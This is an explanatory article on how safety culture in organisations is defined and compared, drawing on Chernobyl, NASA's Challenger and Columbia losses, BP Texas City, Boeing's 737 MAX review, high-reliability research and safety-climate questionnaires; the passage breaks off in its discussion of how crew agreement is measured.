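# Safety culture in organisations, industries and states, and how to compare it

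## What safety culture is and what comparing it requires

Safety culture is the shared values, beliefs and practices that determine how much weight an organisation gives to safety against its other goals, such as output, cost and speed. Nuclear safety experts coined the term in 1986, after the Chernobyl accident. People in aviation, rail, health care and the oil and chemical industries have since adopted it. Researchers, inspectors and companies now try to measure safety culture, often to compare one organisation, industry or country with another.

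### Chernobyl and the first definition

On 26 April 1986 the operators of the fourth reactor at Chernobyl, in Soviet Ukraine, were running an electrical test at very low power when the reactor's output surged and explosions destroyed the core. Four months later the International Atomic Energy Agency brought more than 500 experts to Vienna to hear the Soviet account. Its safety advisory group wrote up the conclusions in a week, as the *Summary Report on the Post-Accident Review Meeting on the Chernobyl Accident* (1986). The group traced the root cause to the "human element" and called for a "nuclear safety culture" to supplement written procedures, but left the phrase open to interpretation.

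The IAEA's *Safety Culture* (1991) defines safety culture as the "assembly of characteristics and attitudes in organizations and individuals" which ensures that nuclear plant safety issues receive, "as an overriding priority", the attention "warranted by their significance". By 2016 the Agency had widened the wording from nuclear plants to protection and safety in general, as ICRPaedia's *Safety culture* (2019) records. Both versions describe an ideal, so on a strict reading an operator that neglects safety has no safety culture at all. Comparing operators requires a neutral sense of the term, in which every organisation has a safety culture and some have a bad one.

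The IAEA's advisory group meanwhile revised its first account of the accident. *The Chernobyl Accident* (1993) moved the emphasis from the operating staff to the faulty design of the control rods and safety systems. Some of the "violations" reported in 1986 had broken no rule. Soviet experts had told the Vienna meeting that procedures forbade running the reactor below 700 megawatts of thermal power, but no such prohibition existed. Staff at Ignalina, another Soviet-built plant, had discovered in 1983 that inserting the rods could briefly increase the reaction they were meant to stop, but nobody corrected the design. The group concluded that safety culture was deficient among the Soviet designers and regulators as well as at the plant.

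That permanently widened the concept, so that a regulator or a whole national industry can have a safety culture too. It is also a reason for some caution, because the group kept its verdict on culture even though much of the evidence for it had changed. The verdict may well be right, since the group had new evidence of ignored warnings. But investigators can very easily apply a label after the event if it fits both versions of an accident.

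### Climate, culture and two kinds of accident

Safety climate is how staff perceive the real priority of safety where they work at a given time. In 1980 the Israeli psychologist Dov Zohar introduced a 40-item questionnaire to measure it among workers at 20 industrial companies. If a warehouse foreman spends a busy month praising fast loading and ignoring skipped checks, the crew soon learns that speed matters more than safety, and their answers to a questionnaire that month would show it. A new foreman could change those answers within weeks. Safety culture includes more settled beliefs, such as a company's belief that serious accidents happen to other firms, which would take far longer to change.

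Written rules are a poor guide to an organisation's safety culture. *Measuring and Improving Safety Climate in Different Industries* (Zohar, 2016) cites a study of 413 high-risk work groups in which only 19% of daily discussions and 66% of observable behaviours were safety-oriented by the companies' own rules.

A second distinction is between occupational safety and process safety. Occupational safety means protecting workers from everyday injuries, such as a roofer's fall from a ladder. Process safety means preventing rare, large accidents, such as a refinery tank leak in which the vapour ignites and the explosion kills people outside the fence. The British psychologist James Reason made nearly the same distinction between "individual" and "organisational" accidents. His paper *Achieving a safe culture* (1998) argues that culture matters more for organisational accidents.

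A nuclear plant or an airliner has many layers of defence, such as automatic shutdowns, physical barriers, procedures and trained crews. Each layer has holes. Some come from momentary errors, and others from design or maintenance decisions that can go unnoticed for years. An accident happens only when holes in all the layers line up, like holes in slices of Swiss cheese. Because the layers differ in kind and sit in different departments, hardly any single fault can affect all of them, but culture can. Where people have stopped worrying about a hazard, they train less, tolerate shortcuts and leave known faults alone, which Reason considered the worst of the three. Managers at Barings Bank in London noticed before its collapse that tens of millions of pounds were unaccounted for in Singapore, but something else was always more pressing. A miner, by contrast, can see the danger and will usually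 stay wary even under bad management.

This is a plausible argument, but a theoretical one, and its examples come from organisations that had already failed.

A good injury record is therefore weak evidence about explosions. In 2004, Anderson reported no significant correlation at British major-hazard sites between the rate of dangerous substance leaks and the rate of injuries that led to lost working time. Of 110 leaks that arose from maintenance, 93 happened because the organisation had not provided adequate procedures, and 17 because it had failed to ensure that staff followed them. A programme that gets workers to hold the handrail may be worth having, but it does not address leaks caused by inadequate procedures.

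### Three layers, three methods

Edgar Schein, an American organisational psychologist, developed the most widely used account of what a culture consists of. In *Organizational Culture and Leadership*, Schein (2010) separates three layers by how visible they are to an outsider.

The surface level of a culture is its visible practices, which Schein calls artifacts, such as the layout of the building, how people address the boss, and who attends which meeting. An observer can record all this quickly and still misread it. The Egyptians and the Maya both built pyramids, but the Egyptians used them as tombs and the Maya used them as both tombs and temples. Reason gives an example closer to safety. An observer judging by appearance would have rated the Royal Navy's warships highly from the 1860s to the 1880s, but crews polished the watertight doors until they no longer kept water out, because captains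 won promotion for a gleaming ship.

The next level down is stated values, the things members say they believe in. A researcher learns these by reading policies and talking to insiders, and then has to check the answers against conduct. Schein notes that Hewlett-Packard praised teamwork and consensus, while engineers in its computer division found that they had to be competitive and political to get ahead.

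The deepest layer consists of unspoken assumptions, beliefs that have worked for so long that members no longer notice holding them. Anyone who questions one seems foreign or slightly mad. Questionnaires work poorly here because people cannot easily report a belief they are unaware of. Researchers can instead live with the group for a long time. Schein, quoted in nuclearsafety.info's *Nuclear Safety Culture*, describes a quicker way, which is to look for places where practice contradicts stated values and find out what drives the practice. One Chernobyl manager told the chief Soviet investigator that a nuclear plant was only a big samovar, a belief that no safety policy would state but that probably explains more than the policy would.

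This is why the IAEA's *Performing Safety Culture Self-assessments* (2016) has assessors combine documents, questionnaires, interviews, observation and focus groups. A comparison based on one of these methods covers only one layer of culture, and two companies can match at that layer but differ at deeper ones.

### Reason's five components

Schein's scheme applies to any culture. Reason asked what a safe culture needs in particular, and his answer starts with information. When accidents are rare, people forget to be afraid, so they need good data on errors and near misses (events that could have caused harm but did not) to keep them wary. In an **informed** culture, the people who run a system have current knowledge of its hazards. Most of this knowledge comes from staff who made or saw the mistakes, so an informed culture depends on a **reporting** culture, in which staff come forward.

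Reason takes the conditions that encourage people to report from the designers of two successful aviation schemes. These schemes keep reporters' identities confidential, separate the office that collects reports from the people who can punish, respond quickly, and make the form easy to fill in. Above all, staff must trust the system, which requires a **just** culture, where everyone understands which conduct deserves punishment and which does not.

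Drawing the line is harder than it sounds. Reason describes three technicians who each miss a dangerous crack in an aircraft's fuselage at night:

- One set up the work stand and bright lights, as the airline required, and missed the crack anyway.
- Another skipped the stand and walked underneath with a torch to save effort.
- The last also used a torch, but only because the stand was broken, there were no strong lights, the shift was short-handed and the aircraft was about to leave.

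The outcome is the same each time, so it is useless as a basis for punishment. Punishing everyone who broke a rule would mean punishing the last technician, who was trying to get some inspection done with what the company had supplied. Reason would blame only the one who took a needless risk to avoid work. He also rejects a "no blame" policy, because colleagues know who is reckless and lose respect for managers who let them carry on.

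Reason's 1997 book, *Managing the Risks of Organizational Accidents*, completes the list. In a **flexible** culture, authority passes in an emergency to whoever knows most about the problem, whatever their rank. In a **learning** culture, people draw the right conclusions from their data and carry out the reforms that follow.

### The Agency's ten traits

By the 2010s nuclear operators faced several official lists of what a good safety culture contains, including *Traits of a Healthy Nuclear Safety Culture* (2012) from the American industry's Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO). The lists had similar aims but different structures. After workshops in 2016 and 2017, the IAEA, regulators and industry bodies merged them into *A Harmonized Safety Culture Model* (IAEA, 2020), a working document with ten traits. The document lists the traits without grouping them, but sorting them into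 four groups makes them easier to remember.

| Group | Traits | What an observer might look for |
|---|---|---|
| Each person | Individual responsibility; questioning attitude | People stop and ask when they are unsure |
| Those in charge | Leader responsibility; decision-making; work planning | Managers prove an action safe before going ahead, and do not wait for proof of danger |
| Talking | Communication; respectful work environment; raising concerns | Staff have a confidential route that bypasses their own managers |
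| Learning | Problem identification and resolution; continuous learning | Staff log minor faults, and someone checks that the repair worked |

These groups overlap heavily with Reason's. The last two are roughly his reporting and learning cultures, and the others explicitly include leadership and the planning of work.

The drafters conceded that earlier guidance had concentrated on power plants and "western-centric" concepts, and they reworded the traits to translate better. But they say the result closely resembles the existing list of the World Association of Nuclear Operators. A list that translates well may still describe behaviour that means different things in different countries. There is also some doubt whether the categories in such lists are really distinct. When researchers tested an older five-dimension Agency model on 468 workers at a Spanish nuclear plant, a single overall dimension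 fitted the answers better.

### Can anyone score a culture?

Reason summed up the dispute behind the lists as whether safety culture is something an organisation *has* or something it *is*. Some writers take the first view and mean structures, controls and policies, which managers can adjust and assessors can rate. Others take the second and mean the beliefs and attitudes of the organisation's members, which it makes little sense to score.

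The case for scoring safety culture starts from the IAEA group's 1991 premise that attitudes are intangible but lead to tangible signs, which assessors can use to test the underlying attitudes. James Reason adds that it is hard to talk adults out of their beliefs, but changing what they do at work can change what they think. On that view, managers should start with practices, though he regards both practices and beliefs as essential.

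The best reason for doubt comes from Schein, who writes that inferring assumptions from visible signs alone is "especially dangerous" because observers project their own background onto what they see. One assessor may take an informal office as a sign of inefficiency, while another may take a formal one as a sign that the organisation can't innovate. The IAEA's experts expected every operator to respond to their description with "But this is what we do already", and they offered their indicators as questions for self-examination, not as a yes/no checklist. The 2020 model came with the same warning about checklists, but the IAEA also announced that the model would supply criteria for its independent assessments. Some consultants and regulators go further and rank organisations by stages of maturity.

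A score can be useful without capturing everything about a culture, so neither side can settle this dispute by definition. If organisations with low scores go on to have more accidents, the score is informative, whatever one thinks culture consists of. *Exploratory analysis of the safety climate and safety behavior relationship* applies the same standard to questionnaires, counting a factor as key only if it predicts actual safety performance. Cox and Flin's 1998 complaint that belief in safety culture had far outrun the evidence for its usefulness can also be tested. The sceptics are left with a narrower but still serious objection, that a sign which is reliable in one organisation may be misleading in another.

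### Three questions for any measure

*Does it give stable results?* A second team of assessors should reach roughly the same verdict as the first, and a questionnaire should give similar answers a month later if nothing has changed. Safety climate does change, so some drift in the answers is real. But published questionnaires also differ on which factors make up safety climate, and *Exploratory analysis* suggests this is partly because researchers wrote different questions, sampled different workforces and chose different labels.

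A measure of safety culture has predictive validity if it forecasts harm. This is very hard to establish because disasters are rare. Reason put the fatal accident rate in commercial aviation in the late 1990s at about one per million departures. At that rate, an airline with 200,000 flights a year should expect one fatal accident in five years, and has about a 37% chance of none. An airline with twice that accident rate still has about a 14% chance of none. Researchers can therefore barely tell the two airlines apart from accident records alone, let alone confirm that a culture score did. They instead use more common events, such as injuries, near misses or unsafe acts, and then have to argue that these are related to disasters.

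A questionnaire item has to mean the same thing in each setting being compared. Researchers call this measurement equivalence and have statistical tests for it. Schein describes an American manager in Asia who proposes a plan that a subordinate knows will fail. The subordinate says nothing, because correcting a superior would shame the manager, and if asked, may even tell him to go ahead. If both were given the item "I tell my manager when I think a plan is unsafe", both might agree, the American because he usually does and the subordinate out of politeness to his boss. Two plants staffed by such people could then get the same score even though workers speak up in only one.

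## Accident inquiries and field studies

An outsider who read the files, sat in on meetings and talked to staff in private could probably tell those two plants apart, though a questionnaire could not. People have studied single organisations this closely in accident inquiries and field studies. In an inquiry, investigators work backwards from a disaster through memos, minutes and interviews to find out who knew what. In a field study, researchers visit an organisation that is running well and watch how its staff keep it that way. Many of the best-known ideas about safety culture come from a few such inquiries and studies.

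### Columbia

On 16 January 2003, a piece of insulating foam broke away from the space shuttle Columbia's fuel tank 82 seconds after launch and struck the left wing. The shuttle broke up as it re-entered the atmosphere on 1 February, and all seven astronauts died. According to Universe Today's *Columbia Accident Report Released*, 13 board members and more than 120 investigators worked on the inquiry for seven months.

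The Columbia Accident Investigation Board's *Why The Accident Occurred* (2003) uses 22 years of NASA paperwork to examine why the agency continued shuttle flights when it had known since the first one that foam came off the fuel tank. The original design rules allowed no debris from the tank, and engineers built the heat shield to withstand only impacts with about the energy of a paper clip falling off a desk. After the first flight, in 1981, NASA had to replace more than 300 heat shield tiles. It kept flying the shuttle, and foam came off on at least 65 of the 79 missions for which photographs exist.

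NASA required any problem that managers declared an "in-flight anomaly" to be fixed or proven harmless before the next launch. In 1983 a 19-inch piece of foam came off the bipod ramp, a foam wedge near the struts that hold the shuttle to the tank. NASA declared an anomaly, repaired the shuttle's tiles and closed the case without correcting what had made the foam come off. After another loss in 1992, two NASA offices classified the foam inconsistently, one as an "accepted risk" and the other as not a safety issue.

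In October 2002 a chunk from the same ramp on Atlantis's tank hit one of its booster rockets. This time managers decided not to declare an anomaly. They asked the tank engineers to find the cause by 5 December, then let the deadline slip until after two more launches, the second of which was Columbia's.

Before the first of those launches, the manager of the tank project argued that foam had done no dangerous damage in 112 flights, and NASA's headquarters safety office put the chance of the ramp staying intact at 99%. The board later counted seven losses of foam from the ramp in the 72 flights with usable pictures, or about one in ten. The manager's argument from past flights was also weak, because even if each loss had a one-in-four chance of destroying the shuttle, NASA would have had about an 18% chance of getting through the six losses before Columbia's last flight, only four of which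 it had noticed.

Engineers saw the strike on film the day after Columbia's launch and wanted pictures of the wing in orbit. Managers would not request them. They had already decided that foam was a maintenance problem, and could not see why anyone would want a photograph of something that technicians could repair after landing. They also had a February 2004 deadline to meet for a section of the International Space Station. In 1988 NASA had handled a strike on Atlantis quite differently, asking the crew to inspect the damage with a camera on the shuttle's robot arm. (Columbia carried no arm on its last flight.)

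Nobody in the safety organisation stopped any of this. The shuttle programme paid for the safety staff who oversaw it, and decided how much of their time to buy. One official at the Johnson Space Center held four roles across the centre, the programme and headquarters, and so had to independently judge work that was partly their own. NASA told the Columbia Accident Investigation Board in briefings that any employee could halt an operation at the first sign of a problem, but the board found that employees struggled to get dissenting views up the hierarchy. It concluded that management practices were "as much a cause of the accident" as the foam.

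### How a deviation becomes normal

NASA had lost a shuttle in a similar way on 28 January 1986, when Challenger broke apart 73 seconds after launch because a rubber O-ring seal failed in a booster rocket joint. A presidential commission described schedule pressure and missed warnings. The American sociologist Diane Vaughan at first saw the accident as a textbook case of misconduct. Columbia Magazine's *How the Challenger Disaster Became a Case Study* quotes her early impression of "amoral, calculating managers who threw caution to the wind". After long research, she concluded that the accident came from a mistake rather than misconduct.

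Vaughan's book *The Challenger Launch Decision* (1996) describes a cycle that NASA went through many times:

1. Engineers find that hot gas has eroded a seal, which the design does not allow.
2. They analyse the damage and conclude that the joint can tolerate that much.
3. A formal review accepts the risk.
4. The shuttle flies and comes back safely.
5. On a later flight the erosion is a little worse, and the engineers compare it with the last amount they accepted, when they should compare it with the original design.

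Each step has a reason, and nobody has to break a rule or hide anything. But the limit moves each time, and after enough flights the engineers accept damage that would have horrified them at the start. Vaughan called this the **normalisation of deviance**. Aerossurance's *NASA Challenger Launch Decision* quotes her description of it as "an incremental descent into poor judgment".

Once people have accepted a deviation as normal, it is very hard for a worried person to reverse that decision. In January 1985, after three unusually cold nights on the launch pad, a shuttle came back with soot showing that gas had passed one seal and reached the backup. Engineers realised they needed to test the seals in the cold, but the tests had a low priority because such weather seemed unlikely to return. The cold returned a year later, and on the eve of the Challenger launch 34 people in three places held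 a teleconference. Engineers at Morton Thiokol, which made the boosters, recommended a delay. They had almost no data on cold seals, so they could not prove that the launch was dangerous. After two and a half hours the group accepted the risk.

Vaughan adds that two features of NASA kept the cycle going. Staff had come to see tight schedules and budgets as an ordinary part of engineering. Information also lost detail as it passed up through the layers of management, a problem she calls "structural secrecy". Top managers read in a short summary that a review had accepted the risk, but the summary left out the doubts behind that decision.

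Until 1996 the usual explanation of Challenger was groupthink, the tendency of a close group to put harmony before criticism, and *Astronomy* describes how social scientists matched its symptoms to the launch decision. The same accident has therefore supported at least three accounts, each with its own remedy. If managers knowingly gambled, NASA should punish them. If the group suppressed dissent, NASA should run its meetings differently. If the standard drifted, as Vaughan argues, NASA needs people outside the programme who hold the original limits and can refuse to move them. Vaughan's account has the advantage of explaining why engineers as well as managers approved the earlier flights.

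The Columbia board's chapter on the "echoes" of Challenger compares the two accidents at length, but it is not an independent test of Vaughan's theory because she largely wrote it, as *Critical Issues in the History of Spaceflight* (2006) records. The foam paperwork is stronger support for applying her theory to Columbia, because NASA staff wrote it before the accident for their own purposes. It differs from the Challenger paperwork in one important way, which is that the board found no record of growing alarm about foam like the one booster engineers left about the O-rings.

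### Texas City

On 23 March 2005, operators at BP's refinery in Texas City overfilled a distillation tower during a restart, and the escaping fuel exploded. The U.S. Chemical Safety Board, a federal body that investigates chemical accidents, counted 15 dead and 180 injured. It also urgently called for a separate inquiry into BP's safety culture. BP set up a panel for this under James Baker, a former US secretary of state. Although BP paid for the inquiry, *Statement from Carolyn W. Merritt, Chairman and CEO, U.S. Chemical Safety Board* called the panel's work independent and credible.

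The BP U.S. Refineries Independent Safety Review Panel (2007), usually known as the Baker panel, had 11 members and covered all five of BP's American refineries. *Impact of BP Baker Report* (Rodriguez, 2011) lists the panel's methods as interviews, refinery visits, a staff survey and a review of documents.

BP's managers had worked hard on occupational safety, and injury rates had fallen. According to the panel's report, as Izundu quotes it, BP "mistakenly interpreted" the improving injury figures as evidence that process safety was acceptable too. The British figures on leaks and injuries show why this inference is an error.

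The panel's most useful decision was to study refineries that had not exploded. *Baker Panel Report Blasts BP* (2007) quotes the panel's finding that some refineries were "far more effective than others" at process safety, but that all five had significant cultural problems. The panel found complacency and "toleration of serious deviations from safe operating practices" at every refinery, as quoted in Convenience Store News' *Panel Finds Dangerous Conditions at BP's U.S. Refineries*.

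That finding suggests that the trouble came from the company and not from one bad site, which is why the panel directed so much criticism at senior executives. But if four other refineries had similar problems and did not blow up, those problems alone cannot explain the explosion at Texas City. Perhaps Texas City was worse, or the other four were lucky.

The panel also judged, in hindsight, that the refineries would probably have performed better if John Browne, BP's chief executive, had shown the same leadership on process safety as on environmental issues (quoted in MarketWatch, 2007). BP announced on the day of publication that it would carry out the recommendations, as Reliable Plant reported.

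### Boeing after the 737 MAX

Two new Boeing 737 MAX airliners crashed in October 2018 and March 2019, killing 346 people. In *Unsafe at any AUC*, Kroll, Smart and colleagues (2026) blame business pressure for the crashes. Boeing had added a subsystem to the aircraft and argued to regulators that it was safe because a similar one had worked on a military tanker. The MAX version differed in important ways, and Boeing did not tell pilots about the differences.

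In a law passed after the crashes, Congress ordered an expert review of Boeing's safety culture. The panel did not have to investigate either crash. It examined the company as it stood in 2023, after several years of reform, so its work is closer to a medical check-up than to a post-mortem. It reported in February 2024 in the FAA's *Section 103 Organization Designation Authorizations (ODA) for Transport Airplanes*. (The FAA is the Federal Aviation Administration, the American regulator.)

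The panel read more than 4,000 pages of Boeing documents, analysed seven surveys by the company and its unions, and held over 250 interviews of at least an hour each with Boeing and FAA staff. It assessed Boeing against Reason's five components, which the company had adopted as its official model, so it could compare the company's stated approach with what employees knew and did. Most employees lacked a working knowledge of just culture or reporting culture, and they knew even less about the other three components.

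Some of the panel's best evidence is about small arrangements that shape whether people speak up:

- A manager who decided an employee's pay and promotion might also have to investigate that employee's safety report.
- Boeing had opened a confidential reporting portal in 2019, but employees distrusted its anonymity and preferred to tell their managers. Nobody reliably logged what they told them.
- More than 1,000 Boeing employees approve designs and inspect work on the FAA's behalf. A reorganisation had given them some protection from pressure, but the company could still retaliate through pay and the ranking for layoffs.
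- Product safety accounted for about 4% of executives' annual bonus in 2022.

As part of its reforms, Boeing counted how many people completed safety training but did not measure what they had learned. It also changed its engineers' reporting lines on paper, but some engineers still answered to their old supervisors. Schein told researchers to look for such gaps between stated values and practice, and someone who read only Boeing's policies would have missed most of them.

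The panel's evidence also has limits. Boeing supplied the documents, and some interviewees said that Boeing's lawyers had briefed them beforehand. The panel put the burden on Boeing to prove its commitment to safety, so missing evidence counted against the company. Panel members also complained that Boeing staff asked them few questions, and took this as a sign that the company did not seek out views or listen to them. That inference seems weak, since people facing what looks like an audit often keep quiet on purpose.

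On 5 January 2024, while the review panel was finishing its work, the cover of an unused door opening came off a 737 MAX 9 in flight. AviationPros' *FAA Panel Review Indicates Gaps in ‘Boeing’s Safety Journey’* (2024) notes that the review was already under way. The timing makes it harder to dismiss the findings as hindsight, though the panel admitted that quality problems made public during its work had amplified its concerns. In *Review Panel’s Final Report on Organization Designation Authorizations (ODA)* (2024), the FAA accepts all 53 recommendations, 44 of them for Boeing alone, and says it is tracking the completion of each. Boeing already had many procedures, and completing a recommendation may only mean issuing a new one.

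### Studying organisations that work

In the 1980s Todd La Porte, Gene Rochlin and Karlene Roberts of the University of California, Berkeley, wanted to know how some organisations run dangerous technology for years with hardly any serious accidents. They studied American aircraft carriers, air traffic control, the electricity grid and nuclear power plants. Researchers went to sea with carrier crews, watched people at work in control rooms, and asked staff of all ranks what they were doing and why.

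Aircraft carriers were a striking case because crews of mostly very young sailors, many of whom leave every year, launch and land jets on a short, crowded deck. In an incident often retold in this literature, a seaman on the *Carl Vinson* reported that he had lost a tool on the flight deck, where a jet engine could have sucked it in. Officers sent the aircraft in the air to land bases until the crew found the tool. The next day they commended the seaman in a ceremony on deck, and everyone on board learned that it was safe to admit even an expensive mistake.

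Karl Weick and Kathleen Sutcliffe, who study how organisations behave, later distilled this research into five habits of a high-reliability organisation. Dietterich (2018), in *Robust Artificial Intelligence and Robust Human Organizations*, sets them out from a 1999 paper that they wrote with David Obstfeld:

- **Preoccupation with failure.** Staff study every error and near miss. They treat a long quiet spell as a sign that they may have stopped looking hard enough.
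- **Reluctance to simplify.** Managers employ people with different kinds of training and invite criticism, so that an odd event gets more than one explanation.
- **Sensitivity to operations.** A small group always keeps track of the whole system and checks that it is behaving as it does for reasons they understand.
- **Commitment to resilience.** Teams rehearse surprises and practise improvising together.
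- **Loose structures.** Decisions go to whoever knows most, anyone can stop work, and news of a problem spreads widely instead of following a fixed reporting path.

NASA's handling of the foam was nearly the opposite of the first two items on the list. Managers took years of safe landings as proof of safety and classified a poorly understood danger as a maintenance issue. This contrast helps explain why the Columbia board found the list useful.

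The board also compared NASA with the US Navy's reactor programme, which had run for more than 5,500 reactor-years without a reactor accident. The programme's leaders tell staff that if nobody offers a minority opinion, management must supply the criticism. The Navy trained more than 5,000 of its people on the lessons of Challenger, while NASA had no comparable programme for its engineers.

### Do some systems fail whatever their culture?

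The Baker panel's report opens with "Process safety accidents can be prevented." The American sociologist Charles Perrow had argued for years that in some industries this is false. His book *Normal Accidents* (1984) grew out of the partial meltdown at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in 1979, and it bases its argument on two properties of a technology.

A system is complex, in Perrow's sense, if its parts can affect each other in ways that designers did not foresee and operators cannot see at the time. It is tightly coupled if one failure quickly sets off the next, leaving no slack for anyone to intervene. A university is complex but loosely coupled, so a problem in one department rarely stops the others from working. A dam is tightly coupled but simple. A nuclear plant is both complex and tightly coupled, and Perrow thought that small faults in such a plant will sooner or later combine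 into a disaster, however careful the staff are. Extra safety devices help less than one would hope, because each is another part that can interact with the others.

Perrow also argued that no way of organising the staff would solve this, because tight coupling and complexity require incompatible arrangements. Tight coupling requires central control and drilled responses, since there is no time to argue, but complexity requires people on the spot who can work out what is happening and improvise.

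The Berkeley researchers thought they had seen organisations do both. An aircraft carrier runs by strict rank on a quiet day, but when the pace rises, authority moves to whoever understands the problem. The Columbia Accident Investigation Board agreed that this ability is the hallmark of a high-reliability organisation, and judged that NASA had lacked it. NASA's engineers organised themselves quickly and well after the foam strike, but had little direct connection to the managers who could act on their views.

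Scott Sagan, an American political scientist, tested both views in *The Limits of Safety* (1993). He chose the control of US nuclear weapons, a case that ought to favour the Berkeley view. Leaders cared intensely about avoiding an accident, money was plentiful, there were many backups, and nobody had ever set off a nuclear weapon by mistake. Sagan reasoned that if Perrow was right even there, the archives should record alarming near misses, some caused by the safety measures themselves.

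Scott Sagan's *The Limits of Safety* describes many close calls with American nuclear weapons. On 25 October 1962, during the Cuban missile crisis, a guard at an air base in Duluth, Minnesota, shot at a figure climbing the fence, probably a bear, and set off the sabotage alarm. At Volk Field in Wisconsin, faulty wiring made the wrong alarm sound, and pilots ran to interceptors armed with nuclear weapons, believing that war had begun. An officer stopped them by driving his car onto the runway. In 1968 a bomber carrying four hydrogen bombs crashed near the early-warning radar at Thule in Greenland. It had been flying there so that its crew could confirm whether an attack had destroyed the radar. If its bombs had gone off, they would have produced the same signal as an attack.

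Sagan concluded that Perrow's theory fitted the history better. He also found that the military learned badly, because officers had reasons to play down their mistakes and to record narrow escapes as successes. The Columbia board borrowed his phrase for this, turning "the experience of failure into the memory of success".

La Porte replied in 1994 that Sagan was attacking a straw man, because the Berkeley group had described how certain organisations behaved and had never claimed that those habits guaranteed safety. His reply has some merit, and the near misses can be read either way. A follower of Perrow would call the car on the runway luck, while a follower of Weick would call it resilience, since an officer saw the problem and improvised. Sagan's evidence shows convincingly that good intentions and backups leave more danger than the clean record suggests, but it cannot show how much worse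 things would have been in a more careless organisation.

Perrow's claim is also hard to test unless someone specifies how often "sooner or later" is. Even the Navy's record is consistent with it. With no accidents in 5,500 reactor-years, the usual 95% confidence limit still allows a true rate of about one per 1,800 reactor-years, or one accident roughly every 18 years in a fleet of 100 reactors. A culture that made accidents ten times rarer would be well worth having, even if it never eliminated them. The Columbia board took roughly this view. It used high-reliability research to describe the culture NASA should have and Perrow to warn against relying on extra layers of protection, and it worried that managers who think accidents are inevitable will accept risks they could remove.

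### What the choice of cases hides

Suppose that staff at 700 of 1,000 refineries tolerate recurring deviations, that this has no effect on the risk of explosion, and that ten refineries explode by chance. Investigators would probably find tolerated deviations at about seven of the ten, and would name culture as a cause in each of those reports. To learn that the habit was harmless, someone would have to visit the 990 refineries that did not explode and find it just as common there. Inquiries rarely do this because they are set up to study accidents.

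Field studies of high-reliability organisations also lack a comparison group, because they cover only safe organisations. If most aircraft carriers and nuclear plants reward people who admit mistakes, that may be why they are safe, but the Berkeley researchers did not check whether many accident-prone organisations do the same. The organisations they studied also had much in common besides culture, such as generous budgets, constant training and a public that would not forgive a disaster. Any of these could partly explain their safety.

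This selection on the outcome limits what anyone can conclude from the resemblance between NASA in 1986 and in 2003, or from the contrast between NASA and the Navy. The Columbia inquiry board, for example, reported that Air Force rockets, which the non-profit Aerospace Corporation checks before launch, had a 2.9% probability of failure, against 14.6% for commercial ones. Independent checking may well explain much of the gap, but the Air Force may also buy more reliable rockets or spend more on each launch.

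Comparisons within a single organisation are more informative because budget, technology and staff stay roughly the same. The Baker panel's five refineries are one example, and NASA is another. NASA grounded its shuttles, sometimes for months, when it found faulty wiring or cracked parts that could obviously lead to the loss of a vehicle, so it was not careless about danger in general. It misjudged faults that kept recurring without doing much harm, as Vaughan's theory predicts.

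### Hindsight

Investigators also know the outcome of the events they study. In 1975 the psychologist Baruch Fischhoff gave people an account of a little-known war between the British and the Gurkhas of Nepal, and told different groups different endings. Whichever ending they heard, people tended to say that the facts given had made it likely, and to pick out the facts that pointed to it as the important ones. This tendency is called hindsight bias, and accident investigators are especially exposed to it. The October 2002 foam strike looks like an obvious warning now, but at the time it was one of many oddities on an experimental vehicle, and uneventful flights followed most of them.

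The Columbia board nearly made this mistake itself. Five of the seven known losses from the ramp had happened on Columbia's flights. Members at first thought NASA should have spotted such an obvious pattern, and were ready to criticise its engineers for a lack of curiosity. They then checked the photographs and found that cameras had captured the relevant part of the tank on 26 of Columbia's 28 missions, but on only 14 of Discovery's 30. The pattern probably reflected which shuttles carried cameras.

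The best protection against hindsight is an assessment written before the accident. NASA had several, and they disagreed. In 1996 its official safety advisory panel found that handing shuttle operations to a single contractor had created no unacceptable risk. In 1999 another outside team warned that the programme was using past success to justify taking more risk, and that its safety staff were not independent enough. The 1999 warning is more impressive than anything the board wrote four years later, because the team could not have known about Columbia. But a NASA administrator in 2002 had both assessments and could have quoted whichever was more convenient.

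### Why the close studies are still worth having

For all these faults, inquiries and field studies can trace how a decision came about, and a score cannot. If someone had given NASA's shuttle staff a questionnaire in 2002, many would probably have agreed that their managers put safety first, and meant it, because normalisation had removed the sense that anything was wrong. (Boeing is an easier case, because its employees knew that they were afraid of retaliation and told the interviewers.)

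Investigators could see the change at NASA only by comparing two decades of documents and noticing that the wording had grown milder. In 1981 the rules banned debris. By 1992 NASA accepted it as a risk, and in October 2002 it was an item on a to-do list.

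## Staff questionnaires and whether they predict accidents

An inquiry like the Columbia board's takes months and covers one organisation, while a questionnaire takes much less work. In one month of 2007, 8,198 employees of a multinational chemical manufacturer filled in an online safety questionnaire, which gave the company a score for each of 82 sites. Payne, Bergman and colleagues (2010), in *Leading and lagging*, used those scores to test whether a questionnaire can predict spills and fires.

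### From answers to a score

A safety climate questionnaire is mostly a list of statements that people rate by how far they agree, usually from 1 (strongly disagree) to 5 (strongly agree). The chemical company's form had 12 statements. Its own safety staff wrote most of them, and a few came from earlier research or from the survey the Baker panel used at BP's refineries. Respondents agreed most strongly with "Every health and safety-related incident at this site is taken seriously and investigated", which averaged 4.4 across sites. They agreed least strongly that their site had systems to prevent out-of-date drawings, which averaged 3.4.

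People often base safety questionnaires on interviews and focus groups in a single industry, so the questionnaires vary a great deal. Beus, Payne and colleagues obtained 29 for *Safety Climate and Injuries*, with between three and 69 items each. Some researchers treat safety climate as a single theme, while others divide it into as many as 12, most commonly management's commitment to safety, safety systems, risk, work pressure and competence. Kvalheim (2017) says researchers seldom repeat the same questionnaire over long periods, so they know little about how stable its results are.

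The researcher first reverses the scores for negative statements, so that a high number always means a better climate. A 2 for "People here skip checks when they are busy" becomes a 4. The researcher then averages each person's answers, and averages those results across each crew or site. Both averages lose information. For example, a site could raise its score by getting even better at investigating incidents while its drawings stayed out of date, and an engineer who trusts a wrong drawing may cut into a live pipe.

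Who answers also matters. The chemical company invited 16,000 staff, and only about half responded. The others may have had more to complain about, or may have been too busy.

### When the average describes a shared view

Safety climate is supposed to be something that a group of people perceive in common. Before treating an average as a crew's climate, a researcher therefore has to check that the crew agrees. The usual index for one item on a five-point scale is

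r = 1 − s²/2

where s² is the variance of the crew's answers. The 2 is the variance that would result if all five answers were equally common. (They would lie 2, 1, 0, 1 and 2 points from the middle, and the squares of those distances average 2.) If everyone gives the same answer, r is 1. If answers are as scattered as random ticks, r is about 0.

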